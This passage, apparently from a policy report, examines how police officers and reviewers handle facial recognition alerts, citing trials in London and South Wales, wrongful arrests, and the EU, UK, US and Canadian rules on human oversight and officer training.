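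Several practical arrangements made officers more likely to stop people. At Stratford, officers stood close to the cameras so that they could catch people, which left only seconds before a flagged person walked past. To gain time, reviewers sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the faces. Every time they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even when the reviewers later rejected the match. At Romford, the reviewers adopted a rule that officers would intervene if the reviewers disagreed with each other.

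Equipment failures also slowed officers down. In Soho, a reviewer whose radio and tablet had both failed decided almost instantly that a match was good and ran after the man. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, add that he was the wrong man, and that a calmer look at the pictures showed moles on only one of the faces and a difference in eye colour between the two.

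The next day, a hasty stop turned out to be correct. One officer left the van to stop a man while a colleague was deciding that he was probably the wrong age to be the person in the watchlist photograph. The man was the day's only confirmed match. Reviewers rejected six of the other eight alerts, and officers lost the other two people in the crowd. Even so, an officer who remembers the one success may be quicker to leave the van next time.

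Boredom may have had a similar effect. The second Stratford trial produced one alert in ten hours. It matched a woman with a watchlist entry for serious firearms offences, and the bored people in the room rushed to respond. Officers lost her in a shopping centre, found her again on its security cameras and learned that she was not the woman on the watchlist. Fussey and colleagues suggest that a rare alert after a long wait is a relief, and that people become readier to act on it. They based this interpretation on what they saw and did not measure the effect, but an officer wearing a camera who gets an alert once a fortnight could feel the same.

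### Officers with alerts in their hands

The two Romford trials come closest to a body camera that sends alerts to its wearer. Officers in the street carried phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The devices also showed possible matches that scored below the 0.55 threshold, so these officers saw weaker matches than the reviewers did.

The police intended the devices partly as a second check. After the reviewers in the control room accepted a match, an officer who could see the person would confirm or reject it. In practice, officers with devices never rejected a match that the reviewers had accepted, but they often stopped people whom the reviewers had decided to leave alone.

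At the second Romford trial, officers with devices made the decision to stop someone at least five times. The match was correct in two of those stops and wrong in three. It was correct in six of the 17 other stops across the six trials. The numbers are very small, but there is no sign in them that seeing the person helped officers judge matches.

In one of the three mistakes, the system matched a 14-year-old boy in school uniform with a score of 0.56. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street, where he was visibly distressed. The control room rejected the match only after the officers had stopped him.

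Both correct stops would have been lost or delayed if the officers had waited for the reviewers to confirm the match. The reviewers were still deliberating in one case and had rejected the match in the other, where the officers went on to arrest a wanted person. So the reviewers also made mistakes, and a force that let them veto every alert would miss some people it was looking for.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both people have to agree or either can act alone. In the Maryland experiment described earlier, volunteers who saw a "same person" label accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. If two such people judged each alert independently and both had to accept it before anyone acted, they would act on about 6% of false alerts and 52% of true ones. If either could act alone, they would act on about 44% of false alerts and 92% of true ones. The Romford officers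 were supposed to work under the first rule but drifted into the second. Sending each body camera alert to the wearer and a remote reviewer at the same time would make the same drift likely.

### South Wales

South Wales Police ran its own trials between May 2017 and March 2018, and its officers accepted a much smaller share of alerts than officers in London, who acted on 62%. At the first event, the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, officers accepted 78 of the system's 2,632 alerts, or 3%. Fussey and colleagues attribute many of the bad alerts to poor watchlist photographs, some of them from foreign police forces or surveillance operations. At the other events in their table, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%.

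The Welsh officers may have seemed better at spotting errors only because the software made more obvious ones. They had also seen it fail hundreds of times in a few days, and one operator grew visibly frustrated and stopped trusting its alerts. When officers disagreed about a match, those in London always went ahead with the stop, but the Welsh officers did not.

The Welsh figures can't settle the question because Davies and colleagues count a match as a "confirmed" true or false positive according to what the operator wrote in a logbook. If an operator wrongly rejected a correct match to a wanted man, the log would record a false alert by the software and a correct decision by the operator. The logs also left about a quarter of alerts unresolved. London's dataset is much smaller but more informative, because officers checked the identity of everyone they stopped.

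Similarity scores influenced officers in both Wales and London. The Welsh force trained its operators to ignore the scores and compare the faces, but operators often read high scores aloud and accepted more matches as the scores rose. In London, a high score was sometimes enough to convince officers. Fussey and colleagues treat this as officers deferring to the scores instead of using their own discretion. That is partly fair, but the scores in the London trials did separate right matches from wrong ones, so officers who ignored them would have lost useful information. It would have been better to tell officers how often matches with a given score, such as 0.56, were correct.

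Some officers also considered the offence listed on the watchlist when judging a match, although the offence is not evidence of whose face is in the picture. South Wales Police coloured its watchlist entries by category, and operators worried when they could not find someone marked red, which meant dangerous. This is a real-world example of the effect Stewart and Kukucka found using invented criminal histories.

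### What the police count now

The software has improved greatly since these trials, and London's police now use it routinely. They had made about 2,500 arrests with it since the start of 2024, according to a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. In Croydon, south London, the force put cameras on lampposts and buildings for a six-month pilot that ended in March 2026. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Officers could monitor them remotely instead of from a van, Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports.

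Arrests show that the system finds wanted people, but not how well officers reject false matches, since an officer who stopped everyone the software flagged would make at least as many arrests as a careful one. Arrest totals can also include people the software never matched. At the first Romford trial, police arrested eight people, but only two of those arrests followed alerts from the main cameras. Two of the others had reportedly walked past the information boards and then run down a side street. Officers chased and searched them, then arrested them for drug-related offences.

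A stop without an arrest is not necessarily a mistake. A Reuters reporter watched officers in central London question a man briefly and let him go. The police said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant.

The ten false alerts that the Met counted in the year to September 2025 are more useful for judging the officers. Officers did not stop four of the people, according to BBC News, and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers caught 40% of the known false alerts if they let all four people go because they had noticed the error, but fewer if they lost some of them in a crowd.

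Ten alerts are too few for a reliable percentage, but 40% is no better than the 53% maximum from the earlier trials. Londoners face far fewer false alerts per stop than in 2019, which seems to be due to the software, the photographs and the threshold. There is no evidence that officers have become better at rejecting the false alerts that remain.

In Soho in December 2018, officers stopped someone after a false match, scanned their fingerprints and found that they were wanted for a different offence that did not qualify for the watchlist. They arrested the person. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live facial recognition, told Reuters, "There's never been an arrest on the back of a false alert." She presumably meant that nobody has been arrested in place of someone else.

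### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, was one of the people the Met's system misidentified. In February 2024 he passed a facial recognition van near London Bridge on his way home from volunteering. He later told the BBC that officers stopped him, said he was wanted, asked for his fingerprints and warned him that he could be arrested. He said they held him for 20 to 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport.

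Like an officer wearing a camera, and unlike a reviewer at a desk, the officers could ask Thompson his name, listen to his answers and look at his face for as long as they liked. Even so, they did not quickly dismiss the alert. Once they had told him he was wanted, he had to prove that he wasn't. The script for the earlier London trials instead instructed officers to explain that the system had produced an alert and that they wanted the person's name to check whether the alert was accurate.

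Thompson calls the technology "stop and search on steroids". He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the Met to court and lost in April 2026.

His stop took place before the year in which the Met counted ten false alerts, so it is not one of the six brief conversations. If it had been, it would appear in the published figures like the others, as a false alert that led to no arrest. To learn how its officers handle errors, a force would have to record how long each person was held and what persuaded the officers to let them go.

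### New Orleans and Mobile Fortify

The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that software had been sending live alerts directly to New Orleans police officers' phones since early 2023. The alerts came from Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation with more than 200 facial recognition cameras around the city. An app showed officers each possible match and the person's location. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

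A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in serious crimes, and it required searches to go through trained examiners at a state centre. The phone alerts bypassed those examiners. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 while she checked whether they complied with the law. The Post found that police had left all of these cases out of the facial recognition reports they had to give the city council. Researchers therefore can't use those reports to find out how often officers looked at an alert and decided it was wrong.

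Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration officers use to photograph a person and search government databases for the face. The officer chooses the person before the app runs a search. 404 Media, a technology news site, revealed the app in 2025 and reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different names for the same woman, both wrong.

An immigration agent testified in court in Oregon, WIRED reported, that he moved a handcuffed woman who was looking down so that he could photograph her face, and that she cried out in pain. The facial recognition app's suggested match was a woman called Maria. The agent considered this "a maybe", and officers called out the name to see whether she would react. When she did not, they took another picture, and the app returned a different person. The agent said that the app gave no confidence level for its matches and that he had to compare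 the eyes, nose and mouth himself.

The agent's doubts were reasonable, and he tried to test the match by calling out the name, since the woman's reaction was information the software did not have. The test was weak because a frightened woman might not answer to her own name. His doubts also did little to protect her, as she was already in custody and he still cited a "possible match" among his reasons for thinking she was in the country illegally.

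Officers may also have had instructions that discouraged them from doubting a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that immigration officials regarded a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of someone's status. He said that an officer could disregard evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. If officers followed this rule, an officer could compare the faces correctly and still have no power to overrule the match because of contrary evidence.

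One court case can't show how often Mobile Fortify is wrong. This case became known because a lawyer could question the agent under oath, and most people an officer photographs in the street never get that opportunity.

### Wrongful arrests after retrospective searches

American detectives who had weeks to check a match have made mistakes similar to those of officers who had little time to react to a live alert. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. That count was a minimum, because police often do not disclose that they used the technology, and it is now out of date. In April 2025, for example, New York police arrested a man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described.

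Robert Williams was the first person known to have been arrested in this way. Kashmir Hill reported his case in the New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). The case began in October 2018, when a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit.

1. Police obtained a still from the shop's security video, which showed a heavyset man in a baseball cap.
2. The Michigan State Police searched for the face in a database of photographs. The results included Williams's driving licence photograph. The report to the detectives warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.
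3. Detectives put the photograph in a set of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She chose Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same security video.
4. On the strength of her choice, police obtained a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.
5. During questioning, Williams held the still beside his own face. The detectives could see that he was not the man in the picture.

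Between the second and third steps, nobody looked for evidence that did not depend on the man's appearance, such as where Williams had been at the time. The witness did not provide an independent check, because she compared the same face with the same photograph as the software had. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the thief, so she was likely to see the resemblance too.

The people in Detroit had a written warning, a trained examiner and more than a year to investigate, but each could assume that someone else would confirm the match. Detroit later settled Williams's lawsuit. The case is a reason to be wary of counting a body-camera wearer and a remote reviewer as two checks if both only look at the pictures. The man at the door in the earlier example would be safer if one of them asked for his date of birth.

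### The alerts that officers rejected

Wrongful arrests and lawsuits reveal only the failures of human checks. When an officer sees that an alert is wrong and takes no action, there is usually no victim, complaint or news report. Cases such as Thompson's and Williams's therefore prove that human checks can fail, but not how often, because the number of wrong alerts that officers have rejected is unknown.

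Police statistics report arrests and known false alerts, and sometimes no errors at all. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate, with 61 alerts in three months and no false positives. If that is right, officers in Sussex had no errors to catch, so the figures don't show how they would respond to a false alert.

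The number of alerts that officers rejected is available only for the older trials in London and South Wales, and nobody checked whether those officers were right. In London, officers rejected alerts for 16 people, who walked on unaware that the system had flagged them. Each decision may have been correct, or it may have let a wanted person go.

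## Who must authorise the cameras, and what does the law require of overseers?

Commanders decide which alerts officers and reviewers must check, within limits set by law. The European Union bans most live facial recognition by police, while Britain leaves many of the choices to police policy. In North America, the rules vary by state or province. Few of these laws mention body cameras, so their effect often has to be worked out from rules for other cameras.

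### Five decisions for a commander

London's Metropolitan Police has published its rules for live facial recognition with street cameras. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on whether the rules are lawful, describes them in detail. The table lists five of the decisions made under these rules and the difficulties a body camera would add.

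| Decision | London's rules for street cameras | Difficulty with a body camera |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be listed? | It depends on the purpose. At a crime hotspot, the list can include people wanted by the courts and people suspected of offences common in that area | One officer may deal with a burglary, a missing child and a domestic dispute in a single shift |
| What threshold applies? | 0.64 since 25 July 2024, up from 0.6 before that month | Nobody has published tests showing how often a given threshold would produce false alerts |
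| When is searching on? | At a permitted place, for one of three purposes, after an authorising officer has found the search proportionate | If recording starts the search, it happens wherever the officer is |
| Who can suspend it? | The deployment's tactical commander, who has "absolute discretion" | The commander may not see the scene, and the wearer may have to stop recording evidence to stop the search |
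| Who outside the force can see the records? | The public can read the policy and impact assessments, but the board that oversees the technology is internal | An outside inspector would also need the rejected alerts and the video |

Such decisions can have a large effect. Between January and 10 September 2024, 2.1% of the Met's alerts were false. In the rest of the year, the force counted no false alerts among 453. At the earlier rate, there would have been nine or ten. The higher threshold probably helped, but it began in July and new watchlist rules followed in September, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

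The police must also be allowed to use the photographs on a watchlist. The ICO found that forces need to check more carefully whether they are, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Merseyside Police has avoided deploying facial recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots.

London's policy forbids officers from stopping someone automatically because of an alert. They must assess the match first, and an alert alone should not normally justify an arrest, search or detention. But subject to that assessment and any risk, the "general expectation" is that they will engage with the person. This is narrower than the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray observed, although it still favours a stop. The expectation would give little guidance to an officer wearing a body camera, who is often already talking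 to the person.

According to the judgment, when police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge, the man on the watchlist was his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. Either the pictures or Thompson himself made officers doubt that they had the right person, but they continued the stop. A clearer rule about what to do when in doubt might have helped. Better face matching would not have helped much, since the officers already suspected the error.

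### When EU law allows a live search

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate regime for body cameras. Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Where strictly necessary, they may use it to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
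- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find or identify a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, such as murder or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police can't rely on these exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing them, and a country may allow only some of the three, or none. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and limit each use by time, place and the people sought. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

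Most of Edmonton's watchlist would be difficult to justify under these rules, because most of the people on it were listed for a safety flag, and a flag such as "escape risk" does not establish a specific and imminent threat. Many of those wanted for serious crimes might qualify. A court would still have to approve a search limited to a particular place and time, but patrol officers don't know in the morning where the day's calls will be.

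The Act would still apply if the project were called a trial. It exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### Which body-camera alerts are "real-time"?

Under the Act, identification is real-time when the capture of the face, the comparison and the identification all happen without significant delay. The definition includes "limited short delays" so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting briefly. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a delay is generally significant once the person is likely to have left the place.

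Applied to body cameras, that gives the following results. They are an interpretation of the definition, not rulings by a court.

| Arrangement | Is it real-time? |
|---|---|
| The wearer receives a live alert | Yes |
| A remote reviewer checks the alert for 30 seconds before the wearer receives it | Almost certainly, because the person is still there |
| The camera searches in silent mode and reviewers see the results after the shift | Unsettled |
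| Police search stored video days later | No, but other limits apply |

The word "identification" is ambiguous in silent mode. If it means the software's match, all three steps happen within seconds and only the notification is late. If it means a person learning who somebody is, it happens hours later. The first reading seems closer to the wording, since the definition describes a system and doesn't mention a human recipient. The second is also plausible, because police can't act immediately on a result that nobody has seen. A force could avoid much of the argument by not searching the video until after the shift.

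The location also raises doubt about whether the Article 5 ban applies. The ban would not normally apply inside a private home, which is not publicly accessible. But in the earlier example, the man stands in his doorway and the officer may be in a shared stairwell. The Act does not specify whether the position of the camera or of the face matters, or how freely people must be able to enter a stairwell for it to count as public.

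Under Article 26, police who search recorded video later for a particular suspect or convicted person must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation to make a first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Article 26 also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. Comparing every bystander in a shift's video with a watchlist like Edmonton's would be hard to reconcile with that ban.

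### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 mainly concerns the design of high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification. The maker must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its results, disregard or reverse those results, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Requiring awareness of this bias is less demanding than requiring proof that overseers overcome it, and the Maryland experiment suggests that the difference matters.

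For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also prohibits police from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement is exempt only where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The Act's preamble allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people, so a remote reviewer and the wearer could perhaps fill both roles. The word "separately" seems to require two judgements, but it does not clearly bar the wearer from knowing the reviewer's answer first. The earlier calculation based on the Maryland volunteers showed that requiring two independent acceptances stops many more false alerts but also loses more true matches. A government that wanted to use the exception would probably cite those lost matches and the delay.

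It is also unclear what counts as acting on an identification. An arrest does. Reaching for a weapon after seeing an "armed and dangerous" flag arguably does too, in which case both people would have to confirm the match before the wearer saw the flag. If only formal police decisions count, the force could show the wearer an unchecked warning and still claim to have followed the rule.

Article 26 requires the police, as the system's deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The police must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. As employers, they must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Officers should therefore know about the face search even if the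 camera runs in silent mode.

These duties do not all apply yet. The Article 5 ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to remote biometric identification from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed such high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, police in the EU must obey the Act's restrictions on live searches but do not yet have to carry out its two-person check. EU data protection law already limits how they use biometric data.

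Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks. The original version, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such measures. Lawmakers negotiated the amendments after that proposal, so a force cannot rely on either version and needs to consult the consolidated text for the present duty. The requirement in Article 26 for trained overseers is separate and more specific.

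### What the Bridges judgment said about officers

Britain has left the EU and has no equivalent of the Article 5 ban. In its leading appeal judgment, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (August 2020), civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in public places and won on several grounds.

One problem, the Court of Appeal held, was that the force's documents gave individual officers too much discretion over who could be on the watchlist and where the police could search. The documents allowed officers to list "other persons where intelligence is required" and set no criteria for where the cameras could go. According to Holgate and Farbey, the court did not require the police to remove all discretion or adopt a particular set of rules.

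A body-camera policy would have to answer the same questions. A court might ask who adds the "violent or assaultive" flag, on what evidence and when it expires, even though that category sounds more objective than "where intelligence is required". The Court of Appeal also considered it "crucial" that the system automatically and almost instantly deleted the biometric data of people who did not match. A body camera could do this too, but the police would keep the video as evidence and could later make a new template from the same face.

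The court's other main concern was bias. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and the manufacturer would not disclose details of the training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The force relied partly on a person checking every match before anyone acted.

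The Court of Appeal did not accept the human check as a substitute for investigating the software. People also make mistakes, especially when they identify strangers. The force had broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was.

Arithmetic supports the court. Suppose that software produces ten false alerts about Black women and two about white women among the same number of passers-by. If reviewers catch half of the errors in each group, five Black women and one white woman are still wrongly identified, so the ratio remains five to one. Review would reduce that ratio only if reviewers were more accurate with the faces that the software confuses most often.

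### London's policy in the High Court

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that London's newer policy still gave officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the rules on purpose, place and watchlists work together to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges also rejected the argument that "operational experience" let officers pick locations on a hunch, because they read the phrase as the experience of the whole force.

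The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and brought no challenge under the equality duty. According to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*, the judges described the discrimination argument as "faintly asserted". The High Court therefore did not reconsider what the Court of Appeal had said about bias and human checks. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

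It is unclear whether the court's reasoning would extend to body cameras. London's policy limits searches to defined places. A crime hotspot, for example, is an area about 300 to 500 metres across, and the police must put signs outside the zone of recognition. An officer answering calls can't put up a sign before each conversation, and callers largely determine where the camera goes. The judges refused to speculate about future camera systems, so their ruling is weak support for a force that wants to add facial recognition to its officers' cameras.

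The case may still have influenced command decisions. In *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*, Big Brother Watch credits the case with a new policy that removed broad watchlist categories, including "victims" and "associates". The judgment shows that the Met had decided on a review in March 2024, two months before the claim began, and that it can still include victims of serious crime on watchlists in narrower circumstances. Thompson received a settlement over his stop and said he planned to appeal against the ruling.

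### The law planned for England and Wales

The British government announced new legislation on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a statutory code of practice, compulsory independent testing for bias and a new watchdog. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology if it failed to comply. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the law would also cover other public bodies and set out powers and obligations for authorised users.

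Police would be allowed to use facial recognition only when they believed wanted people could be present in an area. This test is fairly easy to apply to a van parked in a shopping street, but it is unclear how it would apply to a body camera. Few calls would qualify if officers needed a reason to expect a particular wanted person at the address, but nearly all would if it were enough that a wanted person might be there.

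The announcement requires tests of the technology but does not mention testing whether officers reject its mistakes. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, is quoted in it as being reassured by "a real police officer making the final decision". Given the Bridges judgment and how officers have handled false alerts, the law would need to define the officer's role more specifically than that.

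William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn video. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the plans but asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and how much of it will be in the law itself. He had earlier called for an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance, as Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers* reports. An injunction, by contrast, would come only after something had gone wrong. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them.

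On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. By then the Met's phone pilot was about to begin or had just begun. Liberty told LBC that police should not expand the technology until the safeguards exist.

The plan does not cover policing in Scotland, where the justice secretary considers it "premature" to commit to primary legislation, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish police pilot BriefCam video analytics as lawmakers resist LFR legislation*. Scottish police would have to rely on data protection law, human rights law and a code of practice that Webster thinks may not apply to facial recognition.

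### American states and Canada

American rules vary widely. *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes some municipalities that ban police use and others with no clear regulations.

In 2019, California passed a ban specifically on facial recognition in police body cameras. Civil liberties groups feared that the cameras would become "roving surveillance devices", in the words of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in Route Fifty's *Did Body Cameras Backfire?* The ban covered biometric searches of recorded video as well as live use, so silent mode would not have avoided it. It expired on 1 January 2023 because lawmakers had set a three-year limit and did not renew it in time.

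Two older state laws have no such time limit. Oregon requires police forces that use body cameras to have a policy prohibiting facial recognition and other biometric matching on the recordings. New Hampshire also restricts facial recognition on body-camera video. Under rules like Oregon's, the search itself is prohibited, even if a reviewer checks the match.

Washington state's general facial recognition law, passed in 2020, regulates the overseer more directly. When an agency uses the technology to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must provide "meaningful human review" by someone with training and the authority to change the decision. Like EU law, the statute defines human review by the reviewer's training and authority, not by how many errors the reviewer catches. Police also generally need a warrant for real-time identification, except in an emergency or with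 a court order to find a missing person.

Canada has no national statute specifically on facial recognition in police body cameras. Police must follow the Charter and the privacy law that applies to them, which led Edmonton's police and Alberta's privacy commissioner to disagree about a general approval rule. In 2022, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners issued guidance for police on facial recognition and called for a dedicated legal framework, but guidance can't create new offences or powers. Quebec comes closer to a specific rule by requiring an organisation to notify the province's privacy regulator at least 60 days before it starts using a database of biometric characteristics, regardless of the type of camera that captures the faces.

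## What are officers taught now?

Laws in the EU and Washington state require trained people to oversee facial recognition, but let police decide most of what the training covers. No force appears to have published a course for officers who receive facial recognition alerts from their own body cameras. The most detailed public accounts of training are for phone apps, which search for one person at the officer's request. Officers who use these apps have to learn when to start a search. Body cameras that search everyone in view remove that decision, but officers still have to know how to respond to alerts they didn't request.

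### London's hundred officers

The Metropolitan Police began their phone pilot on 17 November 2026. About 100 officers have the app, which compares a photograph with about a million custody images. The officers work in the West End team, in the Territorial Support Group, which deals with public disorder, and in custody suites in Brixton and Croydon, according to LBC.

The force's website calls these officers "trained users", and UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* calls them "specially trained". Neither page states how long the course lasts, what it covers, whether it ends in a test or whether officers have to repeat it. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to ‘trial’ handheld facial recognition tech* reports that the mayor of London put the budget at about £763,000 for around 100 devices. That is roughly £7,600 per device, with no separate figure for training.

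In response to a 2024 freedom of information request, the Metropolitan Police agreed to disclose in full how it selects and trains the staff who verify alerts from live cameras. A similar request about the phone app might succeed.

Officers will get little practice during the pilot. They took 15 photographs in the first 24 hours, which the commander in charge, Nick John, told LBC was more than he had expected. At that rate, each officer would run about one search a week, or 27 in six months. Many of those searches will return a correct match or nothing, so an officer could finish the pilot without seeing the app suggest the wrong person.

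### When may an officer search?

The Met's 32-page policy allows two uses, according to Biometric Update. An officer may identify someone whose identity is unknown or reasonably in doubt, if necessary for a law enforcement purpose. The person might be a suspect, someone wanted by the courts or a vulnerable person who needs help. An officer may also identify someone under arrest or in detention, to assess whether they pose a risk to themselves or others.

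UKNIP describes the first use more narrowly, saying that the officer must believe the person has committed a recordable offence and suspect that they have refused to give their details or given false ones. The first success the force reported does not fit this description. Officers used the app to identify an intoxicated woman who had been walking into traffic and could not say who she was. Unless they had already detained her, only the wider rule would have covered the search, so an officer who had learned the narrower rule might have left her unidentified.

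Public statements about consent differ too. Under the policy, officers should seek consent where practicable, but may take a photograph without it when an existing legal power allows. John told LBC, "We will not be asking for consent." The course would need to make clear which of the two an officer should follow.

Officers must first try other reasonable ways to identify someone. They must tell the person before taking the picture and can't force anyone to pose, according to Cybernews. They may not use the app on anyone they believe to be under 13, and for the first month they could not use it on anyone under 18. They therefore have to guess the age of someone who has often given no date of birth, or a false one.

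### What Welsh officers have to learn

Gwent Police's *Standard Operating Procedures for the Overt Use of Operator Initiated Facial Recognition*, which also apply to South Wales Police, describe a similar app in more detail. Under the December 2024 version, officers must complete training and "knowledge checks" before they get access. The training covers how the system works, how well it performs, and how the person, the surroundings and the equipment can affect the result.

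The procedures do not mention a course length, a pass mark or refresher training. Officers who use the app must be "in date" with first aid and personal safety training, but need only have received the facial recognition training "prior to use". An officer could apparently take the course once and still use the app years later, even if the force has since changed the software or the threshold.

Officers also get some instruction from the app. Each time they start a search, it displays a guide to using the app and a reminder of their legal powers, followed by tips on taking a good photograph. This may partly make up for the lack of refresher training, because officers read the advice just before they need it. It would be hard to do the same with a body camera that sent live alerts, because the wearer would not know when an alert was coming and would have no time to read advice once it arrived.

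Much of the written procedure covers how officers decide to search and what they say to the person. Officers learn the mnemonic ROGER for what to tell them: the reason for the search, the officer's own details, the grounds, an explanation that the app will not save the image, and any recipients of the information (there are none outside the police). Refusing to take part is not an offence, and officers may not use force to obtain a photograph. The American immigration agent who moved a handcuffed woman to photograph her face would have broken that rule.

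The procedures require the officer to decide whether a picture is "recognisable as the Subject", bearing in mind that poor light or an awkward angle may have produced the result. They do not set out a method for comparing two faces, though the course may teach one.

### What the officer sees

The two apps present their results differently, and officers need to learn different things to use them well.

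| | London | South Wales and Gwent |
|---|---|---|
| What does a search return? | The highest-ranked match above the threshold | Up to six pictures above the threshold |
| Does the officer see a name? | Yes, when police demonstrated the app to a journalist | Only after choosing a picture and searching police records |
| How long do the police keep the officer's photograph? | Up to 31 days | Until the officer records a match or dismisses all the results |

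In London, a possible match does not establish identity by itself, and the officer must assess it alongside other information. An officer who is shown only one picture doesn't see the next-closest match, which might look just as much like the person. If a name appears beside the picture, the officer can ask the person their name before mentioning it, which is a better test than asking, "Are you John Smith?"

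The Welsh display can also mislead because the police keep a separate picture from each time they detained someone, so several of the six results may show the same man. An officer could treat four pictures of him as four pieces of evidence, when all four may have come up because he happens to look like the person in the street. Gwent Police warn officers that a search can return several pictures of one person, but not that this might make a wrong match more convincing.

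Hiding the name at first lets the Welsh officer judge the faces before reading anything about the person's past. But the officer records "match" or "no match" only after opening the person's records, which may contain a warrant or a warning about violence. Stewart and Kukucka's experiment with invented criminal histories suggests that this information could influence the decision. Records can also contain helpful details, such as height or date of birth, so it makes sense for the officer to make the final decision after reading them. The app could ask for a provisional decision before showing the records, then save both decisions.

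### What officers must record

Every Welsh search creates an entry in the officer's electronic notebook, which the officer can add to but can't alter or delete. The entry includes the place, the reason and grounds for the search, and the officer's view of the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. It also lists the similarity score of each result, the records the officer opened and the final decision. If the officer abandons a search, the app prompts the officer for a reason.

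Supervisors can read these entries, which gives the force a way to find officers who need more training. The force can also withdraw an officer's access remotely until it has dealt with any concerns. Inspectors must arrange checks on whether each search was justified, proportionate and ethical, but these checks do not have to cover whether the officer judged the faces correctly.

Supervisors would find it difficult to check an officer's match, because the app deletes the photograph once the officer has decided. But the procedures tell officers to record each use on a body camera, so a supervisor could compare the recorded face with the custody picture. London's policy also provides for an audit log, and the photograph may still exist for up to 31 days, which would give supervisors time to check a sample of matches.

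Records can also show whom officers choose to search. Big Brother Watch found that Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four uses of the app in South Wales, although they make up 7% of the population. This doesn't prove that officers chose unfairly, because the people whose identity police have reason to doubt are not representative of all residents. But a course that covered only face matching would not address how officers choose whom to search. Body cameras that search automatically would remove that choice, but officers would still decide whom to stop.

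### National guidance for live cameras

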